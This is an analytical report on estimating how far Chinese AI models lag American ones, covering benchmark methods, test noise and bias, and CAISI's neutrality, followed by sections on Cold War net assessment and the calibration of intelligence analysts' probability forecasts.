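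The same rule gives an average lag of about six months for January to August 2026, using the scores that Epoch AI had on 1 September. The lag ranged from 4.4 to 7.7 months over that period. It fell from 7.1 months on 15 July to 4.4 the next day, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. American developers had first clearly exceeded that score in March, with GPT-5.4 Pro. No Chinese developer improved on Kimi K3 in the next six weeks, and by the end of August the lag had grown back to almost six months.

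### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI reported a four-month lag for open-weight models from January to May 2026, when the average gap was 8 points on the index. These figures seem inconsistent, because the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months.

Most of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeated its fit many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores (bootstrap samples). It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, even if it lost in all the others. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The remaining month is small enough to come from rounding and from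 the difference between a smooth trend line and a frontier that moves in jumps.

The 5 percent rule identifies the most recent closed model that the data cannot clearly separate from the open-weight one, but most readers would take "four months behind" to mean that the two models are about equally good. The rule can also make the lag look shorter when the data are poor. If testers have run a model on only a few benchmarks, its score is noisy, and a noisy score is more likely to come out ahead in 5 percent of the samples.

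Epoch AI's estimates of a seven-month lag for China and a four-month lag for open-weight models come from different rules and different periods. Although most leading Chinese models are open-weight, the gap between the two figures doesn't show that China nearly halved its lag. Epoch AI describes the four-month figure as slightly larger than the average of three months that its earlier study of open-weight models found between January 2023 and October 2025.

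Gaps on the index can also change when Epoch AI updates it. In the data for the open-weight comparison, GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 151.6, a gap of 7.8. In the September data, the same two models had 161.7 and 151.0, a gap of 10.7. But Kimi K2.6's lag when it came out in April was about five months in both datasets, because the first American model clearly above it was still Gemini 3 Pro, from November.

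### Test noise and the choice of tests

CAISI's margins of error make its estimate look precise. The 95 percent intervals for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are each ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. The American frontier had taken about eight months to rise the 460 points from V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's, or roughly 57 points a month. At that rate, a 40-point error would change the lag by about three weeks.

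This margin leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own selection put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of two months. The six-month difference from CAISI's figure is more than eight times the error from test noise. A reader who saw only "800 ± 28" could not tell that the choice of benchmarks could matter this much.

In its guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, NIST distinguishes between how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. A benchmark score is a less certain measure of the second, because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. But a margin of error for similar questions would not cover the disagreement over V4 Pro, because CAISI and DeepSeek used different kinds of tests, and which kinds should count is not a statistical question.

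### Biases and how testers can reduce them

Developers have a reason to publish the results that flatter their models, and these can mislead even when they are accurate. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 two months earlier and Opus 4.8 three weeks earlier, so the lag would have been very short. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was strong at coding for an open-weight model, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In August, Z.ai said that its next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). A single benchmark chosen by the developer is poor evidence about the lag in cybersecurity as a whole.

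Public benchmarks carry the added risk that developers have trained or tuned their models on the questions. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, and concludes that its own estimate may understate their lag. Testers can reduce both problems by writing new tests, keeping them private and deciding which ones to use before seeing any results.

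Outsiders cannot check private tests. If some of PortBench's tasks were faulty, or happened to suit the way American models write code, only CAISI could notice. CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description of the test. It could also release tasks it no longer uses, or let another organisation run the test. ARC-AGI-2 is somewhat better in this respect because a non-governmental organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, keeps the questions.

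Prompts and budgets can shift scores by more than many of the differences in the table. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. This is a large change at the top of a test, where a model that solves 98 percent of tasks has odds of success of 49 to 1 and one that solves 91 percent has odds of about 10 to 1. A tester who gave every model the same plain prompt would understate the ability of any model that needs particular instructions.

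Equal token budgets have a similar weakness, because they put a model that reasons at length at a disadvantage even if its tokens are cheap. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. If the budget were a sum of money, V4 Pro might do better against the more expensive American models. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent programs and budgets. Testers could run each model at several budgets and publish the lag at each one, which would show whether the ranking depends on the budget.

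Safeguards especially affect the cybersecurity results. American developers put filters around their models that block some requests for help with hacking. A tester who left these on would count the blocked tasks as failures and understate what the models can do. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI therefore tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the filters off, though the models could still refuse requests as their developers had trained them to.

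Testing with the filters off is the right way to measure how capable each country's models are, but it is less suitable for measuring what an ordinary user can get from them, because the public versions of American models have the filters on. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack. For a would-be attacker with no special access to American models, the Chinese lag in cybersecurity may be shorter than four months, and on some tasks there may be none. Publishing results with the filters on and off would answer both questions.

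The hardest bias to remove comes from putting several abilities on one scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. Their formula works fairly well, explaining an average of 81 percent of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths.

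If the lag differs between fields, the overall lag depends on how much weight each field gets. GLM-5.2, for example, lags by six months overall but by four in cybersecurity. A separate lag for each field would be more informative but would be based on fewer tests. Kimi K3's cybersecurity rating in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has an unusually wide interval because it comes from a single benchmark. Some versions of IRT give each model several abilities, but they need far more results than most models have.

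### CAISI as a judge in its own country's race

Some observers doubt that CAISI can be neutral, because it is part of the US Department of Commerce. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a news article on the DeepSeek evaluation, says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It objects in particular to CAISI's claim that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. On Artificial Analysis's index, the gap had stayed fairly steady.

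The Commerce Department has given critics some reason for suspicion. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That lead is substantial, but Lutnick greatly overstated it.

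The two organisations use different scales, so both charts could be accurate, and their disagreement about the widening gap is not good evidence of bias. CAISI can better answer its critics by pointing out that it fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the tests on which V4 Pro did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, and later Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test, so it is unlikely to have set the models up badly.

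Neither answer is complete. An organisation can choose its tests in advance and still pick ones it expects Chinese models to do badly on, and CAISI built two of the three benchmarks with the largest gaps. The scores it reproduced come from question-and-answer tests, on which Chinese and American models are close. Those scores show little about whether the agent program and token budgets were fair to V4 Pro on PortBench, which accounts for much of the gap.

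Other organisations' results are more reassuring because they roughly agree with CAISI's. On Epoch AI's index, which uses a different formula, V4 Pro has 149.2 points and GPT-5 has 150, the same match that CAISI found. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 are also close, at 152.0 and 153.3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. CAISI's estimate of six months for GLM-5.2 falls within the four-to-seven-month range.

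CAISI and Epoch AI do not always agree. In December 2025, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In Epoch AI's data from about the same time, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 6.5 points higher than V3.1, more than five months of progress at the frontier's usual speed.

V4 Pro may also not have been the right model to represent China. CAISI described it as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Epoch AI gives a higher score to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier. When V4 Pro came out, the first American model to outscore it was eight and a half months old, while the first to outscore Kimi K2.6 was only about five months old. The two Chinese models' scores are 1.8 points apart and their intervals overlap, so V4 Pro may be the better model. But on Epoch AI's central estimates, CAISI's figure of eight months is about right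 for DeepSeek's lag and too long for China's.

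## Net assessment: how defence analysts compare rivals

A six-month lag between two countries' models doesn't show what either country could do with the better one. Defence analysts had a similar problem during the Cold War, when they could count each side's tanks and missiles but couldn't tell from the counts who would win a war. They developed net assessment, a long-term comparison of rivals that includes their trends, asymmetries and likely ways of fighting.

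*Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) quotes two definitions of net assessment from people who worked in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Eliot Cohen called it "the appraisal of military balances". Stephen Rosen called it the analysis of how national security establishments interact in peace and war. Under either definition, analysts have to study their own side as closely as the rival.

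### The office and its history

In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Andrew Marshall, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued that a country's military power exists only in relation to another country's, and only for particular contingencies, such as a war in a given region. Most published comparisons just listed troops, aircraft and ships. Marshall called this an "evasion", because such lists don't show whether one side's forces could deal with the other's. In 1940, for example, Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that at least matched its own.

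Marshall also doubted that military power is transitive. If A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, A may still not be stronger than C. Any single rating scale assumes transitivity, including the scales that CAISI and Epoch AI fit to AI test results.

By 1972 Marshall was working for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and trying to start a government-wide programme of net assessment. Melvin Laird, the Defense Secretary, objected that nobody had a well-understood method for it. In a March 1973 memo, included in Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), Marshall complained of months of delay and suggested giving up if the work did not start soon. That September, Kissinger's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) ordered the first national net assessment, which was to compare what the United States and the Soviet Union paid to produce,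 maintain and operate similar forces. Marshall moved to the Pentagon in October and directed the Office of Net Assessment until January 2015.

The office stayed small, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to Krepinevich's *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure, reassigned its employees and cancelled its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025). A Pentagon spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to match its strategic priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). Hegseth wanted a replacement within 30 days, according to The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025).

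Yang (2025) argued in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the office's closure would turn the Pentagon toward short-term concerns and raise the risk of miscalculation with China. Krepinevich also defended the office, where he had once worked. But 19FortyFive reported that critics said the office had "lost its way in the past decade or more".

Hegseth later restored the office with a smaller budget, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites a Washington Post report from October 2025. Its current status is unclear, because a June list of key officials from the Department of Defense (2026) puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both sources could be accurate if the office still exists without its old senior post.

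### The steps of an assessment

Marshall never turned net assessment into a fixed procedure. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, recalls that Marshall likened each one to a doctoral dissertation and left his staff to work out how to write it. Watts served in the office twice. But Marshall did circulate an outline in 1976, and Skypek describes four "pillars" of the method: trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. Put together, they give roughly these steps:

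1. Name the competition and each side's objective. The United States wanted its nuclear forces to deter a war, but Marshall thought analysts should also ask what else its leaders hoped to achieve with them.
2. Chart long trends. Small yearly increases in a rival's spending can add up to a large change over a decade.
3. Find asymmetries, the areas where one side has an advantage. In 1970 an American F-4 fighter cost about $4 million and a Soviet MiG-21 about $1 million, so Marshall wondered whether the United States was pricing itself out of the competition.
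4. Study how each side would use what it has, and how it sees the balance. Analysts read the rival's military doctrine and play wargames in which one team takes the rival's part.
5. State the uncertainties. Marshall had little information in 1970 about the training, supplies and readiness of Soviet forces.
6. Diagnose without prescribing. An assessment ends with a few emerging problems or opportunities and leaves decisions about forces to the Defense Secretary.

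The choice of what to count can decide who appears to be ahead. In 1956, the United States had 35 times as many long-range bombers and missiles as the Soviet Union. By 1970 it had slightly fewer, but its bombers and missiles still carried 2.7 times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet ones.

Rivals may also count different things. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attacks, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and bombers, while Soviet delegates wanted to monitor ground forces in Central Europe. Each side tried to convince the other, but Marshall thought the West could have proposed a trade in which the Soviets watched Western ground forces and the West watched Soviet missiles. He blamed a habit of treating only symmetrical forces as equal. The same habit led planners to respond to new enemy bombers with more bombers, even when air defences might have worked better.

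Marshall also warned against treating a government as one rational person. When a Soviet tank marshal argued for more tanks, he was probably speaking for the tank forces. Players in RAND's planning games designed unrealistically efficient forces because they scrapped old weapons faster than real governments do. Marshall concluded that analysts could not forecast a rival's forces more than about four or five years ahead without a better understanding of how military bureaucracies make decisions. Skypek describes scenarios that run 20 to 25 years ahead, which by Marshall's argument can illustrate possible futures but are poor evidence for forecasts.

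### Counting forces in Central Europe

The balance between the American-led NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact shows why the office distrusted counts. The two alliances had different mixes of weapons, so the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency developed a method for adding them up, which Watts explains in detail.

The agency sorted weapons into nine categories and scored each weapon against a standard one. An armoured personnel carrier, for instance, received the score

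0.3F + 0.3M + 0.15S + 0.25T

where F stands for firepower, M for mobility, S for survivability and T for the number of troops it can carry. Analysts multiplied the number of weapons by their scores and by a weight for the category, then added up the results. In one example, an American division had 300 tanks with a combined score of 363. The weight for tanks was 94, so they contributed 363 × 94 = 34,122 points to the division's total of 122,696.

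The weights came from panels of experts on land warfare, who exchanged opinions until they reached a consensus. If they had halved the weight for tanks, the division would have lost 14 percent of its value with the same number of tanks. The seemingly objective totals depended heavily on these opinions.

The Office of Net Assessment used the method in a 1978 study. By this count, the Warsaw Pact's advantage in ground forces in Central Europe grew from 1.5:1 in 1965 to 1.85:1 in 1977. NATO's forces grew by 42 percent over the period and the Pact's by 69 percent.

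The count left out tactical air power, in which both sides had come to think NATO had a substantial advantage, so a reader might be too quick to conclude from it that NATO would probably lose a war. It was also doubtful that force ratios could predict the outcome at all. Watts cites the analyst Robert McQuie, who compared the number of troops on each side in 571 battles from 1600 onward.

| Troops on each side | Battles won by the attacker |
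|---|---|
| Attacker had at least 4.6 times as many | 83% |
| Attacker had 3.5 to 4 times as many | 64% |
| Defender had 1.33 to 4 times as many | 55% |

Attackers with 3.5 to 4 times as many troops as the defender won only nine percentage points more often than attackers who were outnumbered. In an earlier study of 80 defeats, McQuie attributed 64 percent to enemy manoeuvres, such as encirclement, and only 12 percent to losses from enemy fire. A change from 1.5 to 1.85 is therefore weak evidence of who would have won.

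Numbers can still matter despite these results. Commanders who attack while outnumbered often have some other advantage, such as surprise, which would raise their success rate. McQuie also counted troops in single battles, while the Pentagon's ratio weighted weapons across a whole region. Skypek notes that states with larger forces have won most of their wars. In 1940, the Allies had more troops overall but fewer in the sector where the Germans made their main breakthrough.

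Marshall concluded in 1986 that such measures helped analysts follow long trends but "clearly fail as predictors" of military outcomes. The trend was still useful. It worried William Perry, a senior Pentagon official. In 1977 he began a programme that used America's advantage in technology to offset the Pact's numbers with stealth aircraft, precision weapons and satellite navigation, instead of trying to match the Soviets tank for tank.

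### The burden of Soviet military spending

The office also asked how long the Soviet Union could keep up its military effort. In a letter from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975), Marshall distinguished between the size of a military programme relative to the rival's and its burden on the country's own society. Analysts usually expressed the burden as a share of gross national product (GNP), the total value of a country's output.

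On size, the Soviets were ahead. Their programmes would have cost about $93 billion at American prices in 1974, 20 percent more than the United States spent, according to the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*. But in 1973 the agency's economists put the Soviet burden at only 6 or 7 percent of GNP, about the same as the American one. James Schlesinger, who briefly headed the CIA that year before becoming Defense Secretary, thought this could not be right. Marshall agreed. Their reasoning amounts to a simple equation:

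Soviet burden = US burden × (Soviet spending / US spending) ÷ (Soviet GNP / US GNP)

Analysts widely believed that the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one. If the United States spent 6 percent of its economy on defence, the Soviet Union would have had to spend 12 percent of its own to match it. The Soviets were spending more than the Americans, so their share should have been higher still.

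Marshall's 1975 letter gives a reason to be cautious about this shortcut. He wrote that analysts should calculate a country's burden in its own prices, but the comparisons of spending used dollars. Pricing Soviet conscripts at American wages, for example, makes a large army look very expensive. But officials set Soviet prices, so those were unreliable too. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* acknowledges that even the rouble estimate was "a very uncertain measure of burden". The equation was good evidence that the CIA's figure was wrong, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

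| Estimate | Share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1973 | 6–7% |
| Marshall, 1975 | 10–20% |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | 15–17% |
| Marshall, 1987 | 20–30% |
| Marshall, 2001, for the last decades of the Cold War | 35–50% |

By the mid-1980s the CIA had changed its estimate considerably, putting the Soviet burden at 14 percent and the American one at 7. It also estimated that Soviet programmes in 1983 would have cost $235 billion, compared with American spending of $204 billion. Putting these figures into the equation gives a Soviet economy 58 percent the size of the American one, which is roughly consistent with Schlesinger's argument.

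Marshall's estimates rose mostly because he counted more costs. By 1987 he included civil defence, military features built into airliners and fishing boats, and the cost of the Soviet Union's allies. In 2001 he learned from a former Soviet officer, Vitaly Shlykov, about huge hidden stocks of war supplies. He had also come to believe that the Soviet economy was smaller than the CIA thought, which would make the same spending a heavier burden.

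Weapons counts had made the Soviet Union look strong, but the burden estimates suggested that it might not be able to sustain its military spending. Watts thinks the burden contributed to the Soviet collapse in 1991, but accepts that it may not have been the main cause.

### Ahead for what purpose?

A net assessment of AI starts by asking what each country wants AI for. A government worried about hacking needs to know the lag in cybersecurity. One that wants more productive factories may care less about the frontier, because its companies can do a lot with six-month-old models. The main published figures support different conclusions.

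| Area | Figure | Ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 7 times the rival's capacity | United States | Dan Wang, November 2026 |
| Released models, overall | About 6 months | United States | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Released models, cybersecurity | About 4 months | United States | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Industrial robots installed | 295,000 against 34,200 | China | Stanford data cited by Rogelberg, 2026 |

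The value of America's sevenfold lead in computing power depends on how each side uses its chips. If five American companies shared seven units of computing power equally, and the Chinese government put its country's one unit into a single project, each American company would have only 1.4 times as much as the Chinese project. The Chinese field is currently even more crowded than the American one, so an assessor would study whether China might concentrate its chips this way, much as Cold War analysts studied military doctrine.

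Computing power also determines how much work a country can get from its models. If the American and Chinese models were equally good and needed the same computation per task, the lag would be zero, but the United States could run about seven times as many copies and so do about seven times as much work. If the Chinese model needed half as much computation per task, that lead would shrink to about 3.5 times. Efficiency is therefore one of the trends to chart.

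China has an advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. This could matter a great deal if American companies run short of power for their data centres before Chinese companies get enough good chips. Abundant power also makes it easier to use less efficient chips. But a national total includes electricity for homes and factories, so it doesn't show how much power a new data centre could get, or how soon.

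Comparisons of spending have the same problem as the Cold War figures. If export controls forced a Chinese company to pay twice as much as a rival for the same computation, it would get half as much from the same budget. Its spending would fairly reflect the burden of AI development on the company but overstate the size of its effort. Counts of talent can also mislead, because the number of AI graduates leaves out emigration, and the number of researchers working in a country leaves out how easily a rival could recruit them.

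For military use, it matters most whether armed forces can put models to work, but the evidence on this is thin. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the US military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. The staff shortage could slow adoption or let units adopt systems with too few checks. Either would affect the military balance, but nobody can judge the net effect without comparable information about the Chinese military.

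Copying and theft can change the balance faster than any of these trends. Distillation already lets a follower learn from a leader's released models. If a follower stole the parameters of the leader's best internal model, its lag would fall to zero that day. The follower would still lack the leader's chips, so it could run fewer copies, and it might not know how to build the next model. An assessor would therefore treat the security of American laboratories as part of the lead.

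The two governments may also see the balance differently. If American leaders judged the race by the best model and Chinese leaders by the use of AI in industry, both could believe they were winning, or each could worry about the area where it was behind. Estimates of the lag cannot show which is true, or what either government would do if it thought it was losing.

A reasonable diagnosis from the figures in the table is that the United States leads in building and running the most capable models, and China leads in installing the machines that AI might control. The American position depends heavily on computing power and would weaken if Chinese developers became much more efficient, obtained more chips or stole a leading model. This diagnosis is less precise than "six months ahead", but it gives an official a better idea of what could change the lead.

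### Objections and replies

Secrecy makes net assessments hard to correct. Eliot Cohen wrote that many of the office's products were "highly classified" and that some went to only one or two readers (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times). Defenders can reply that officials are franker about their own side's weaknesses in private, and that secrecy did not prevent criticism inside the government. For example, in a memo (Department of Defense, 1974), Marshall agreed with the message of a naval assessment but called its measures "still rather crude" and warned that critics could easily attack them.

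That reply is weaker for AI because private companies hold much of the evidence and make many of the decisions. An assessment that only the Defense Secretary reads would not reach useful critics or important users. Assessors could publish the parts that rest on public data, such as chips, energy and released models, and withhold only what came from secret sources.

Laird's complaint about the lack of a method also still has force. Two competent analysts could choose different trends and asymmetries and reach opposite diagnoses. Marshall's estimates of the Soviet burden show how hard it is to tell who was right. They rose from 10–20 percent to 35–50 percent as he added new costs, and a critic could say that an analyst who keeps widening a definition can reach almost any number. But Shlykov's account of the hidden stocks was new evidence, and the CIA's estimates had moved toward Marshall's.

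Watts replies that every comparison involves judgement, even those that look like arithmetic. The expert panels' weights for tanks support him, as does CAISI's decision to weight five fields of AI equally. This is a reason to state judgements openly, but assessors should still test them. They could do so by adding forecasts with dates and probabilities, which others could later score. Judgements about AI would be easier to test than those about a war in Central Europe that never took place, because new models and adoption figures appear every few months.

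Net assessment may also exaggerate threats. Skypek writes that its practitioners regard relations between states as inherently competitive, so they may overlook chances to cooperate. An office that exists to warn the Defense Secretary of emerging problems also has an incentive to find them. Watts acknowledges that American observers often exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness. Interviews after the Cold War revealed that Soviet leaders had not been poised to launch a nuclear first strike, although many in Washington had believed they were.

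A proper assessment includes the rival's weaknesses. Marshall's work on the burden of Soviet military spending drew attention to a serious weakness at a time when comparisons of tanks and spending made the Soviet Union look stronger every year. Analysts who left out such weaknesses could harm their own country. According to Shlykov, the Soviet Union built up its enormous war stocks because its planners overestimated how many weapons American factories would produce in a war.

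## How accurate analysts' probability judgements are

Adding dates and probabilities to a net assessment lets others check it later. "There is an 80 percent chance that China's lag will exceed six months on 1 March" is an estimative probability, an analyst's judgement of how likely something is. One outcome can't show whether the judgement was sound, because things with an 80 percent chance fail to happen one time in five, so researchers score many judgements together. One large study found that Canadian intelligence analysts were somewhat too cautious, while another found that military officers and officials from NATO countries were far too sure of themselves.

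### Scoring forecasts

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the things judged turn out true. When a perfectly calibrated analyst says "80 percent" a hundred times, about 80 of the statements are true. Discrimination is the ability to tell what happens from what does not. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

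Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f_i − o_i)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f_i is the probability in forecast i, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

Suppose an analyst forecasts whether the lag will exceed six months on each of ten dates. The analyst says 80 percent for five of them and 20 percent for the other five. The lag then exceeds six months on four dates in the 80 percent group and one in the 20 percent group, so the Brier score is 0.16. This score has three parts:

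Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate (the share of all events that happened). Here b is one half, so the uncertainty is 0.25. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the base rate and the share of events that happened in each group of forecasts. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between that share and that group's stated probability. The table compares four analysts who forecast the same ten dates.

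| Probabilities for the two groups of dates | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 50% for every date | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The analyst who said 60 and 40 percent was underconfident, and the one who said 100 and 0 percent was overconfident. Both sorted the dates as well as the first analyst did, and both received the same penalty for misjudging how much they knew. The last analyst was perfectly calibrated but did not distinguish between the dates.

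A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese lag never fell below four months between 2023 and 2025. A forecaster who gave a 100% probability every month that the lag would exceed three months would have had a perfect score of 0 without any skill. Comparing scores from different sets of questions is therefore risky.

### Cautious analysts and overconfident officials

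*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Fifteen analysts in the unit's Middle East and Africa division made the forecasts between March 2005 and December 2011. One analyst, for example, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts wrote the numbers into internal drafts, which their managers reviewed, but left them out of the finished reports. Two outside experts later determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

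The average Brier score was 0.074, which is the uncertainty (0.240) minus the discrimination (0.182) plus the miscalibration (0.016). The analysts put 94 percent of the events on the correct side of 50 percent. Most of their miscalibration was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of it by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 and 90 percent to 100. This reduced the typical miscalibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they chose the correction to fit the same forecasts, and they advised other organisations not to copy it without studying their own forecasts.

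The study left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers because they had no clear outcome. It also left out forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague for a number. These were about 16 percent of all the unconditional forecasts. The Brier score was still good when Mandel and Barnes included these cases. It rose to 0.090 when they gave the unclear outcomes partial values, and to 0.097 when they treated the vague forecasts as 50 percent.

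*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Jeffrey Friedman, 2025) analyses 63,130 judgements made between 2015 and 2023 by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials. The participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were attending courses at four institutions, including the US National War College. Each participant estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

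When participants gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true only 57 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 percent" to everything. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. 96 percent would have scored better by being less certain about every statement.

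Participants were also too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110 percent. An official who asks advisers "What are the chances that China has caught up?" may therefore get a higher figure than the advisers' knowledge justifies. Asking half of them the opposite question would reveal the bias.

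### Why the results differ

The two groups worked under different conditions. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they specialised in, consulted colleagues and had to defend their forecasts to managers. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability encouraged caution. Friedman's participants answered alone, on subjects from oil exports to refugees, under instructions not to look anything up. Friedman describes the results as a measure of intuition rather than of finished analysis. He argues that intuition still matters because leaders often decide under time pressure and first impressions influence later analysis.

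The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the difference. People tend to be overconfident about hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, about easy ones. An analyst writing a report can also avoid subjects that are too hard to judge, while a survey participant has to answer the questions given. But easy questions cannot fully explain the difference, because the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts than on the easier ones. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for easy topics being the main reason.

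Base rates can also make one group look better than another. If nine out of ten statements in a survey are false, a person who always says "10 percent" will seem well calibrated, but the same habit will look badly overconfident if half the statements are true. The Canadian analysts did not benefit from a lopsided base rate, because an uncertainty of 0.240 means that either 40 or 60 percent of the events happened. But a balanced base rate does not prove that the questions were hard, since an analyst can word the same easy judgement as "there will be a war" or "there will be no war".

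Smaller American studies gave mixed results. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's finding that 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared 99 forecasts in intelligence reports with those of a prediction market, where participants bet on outcomes, and found the reports poorly calibrated. The reports contained few numbers, so Stastny and Lehner asked other analysts to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, points out that these analysts' estimates closely matched their own forecasts. The calibration scores may therefore reflect these analysts' own views as much as the content of the reports.

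How to interpret a judgement of "90 percent" depends on how the speaker arrived at it. Friedman's results suggest lowering the figure to about 60 percent, while the Canadian correction would raise it to 100. A reviewed assessment of China's lag by a team of specialists is more like the Canadian forecasts, and an official's answer to a question at a conference is more like Friedman's survey.

### Precise numbers and short training

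*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested how rounding affected the accuracy of 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The forecasts were consistently less accurate when rounded into broader categories, including those that match the verbal expressions recommended to intelligence analysts. This is evidence against the view, held by many officials, that nobody can tell a 60 percent chance from an 80 percent one.

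Suppose a forecaster says "60 percent" about half of the events and "80 percent" about the rest, and both figures are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is 0.20. If an editor replaces both figures with "likely" and readers take that to mean 70 percent, the score worsens to 0.21. The loss is small, but it comes from discarding information the forecaster already had. Friedman and colleagues recommend keeping the verbal descriptions and adding numbers to them.

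Overconfidence persists whether people express probabilities in numbers or in words. In Friedman's 2025 survey, some participants answered in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

Brief training helps somewhat. Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen participants an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took two minutes on average to read. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 others who did not see it. This improvement of about 6 percent came nearly all from greater caution, and the trained group still did worse than if it had always answered "50 percent". Participants took only one survey, so the effect may have been temporary.

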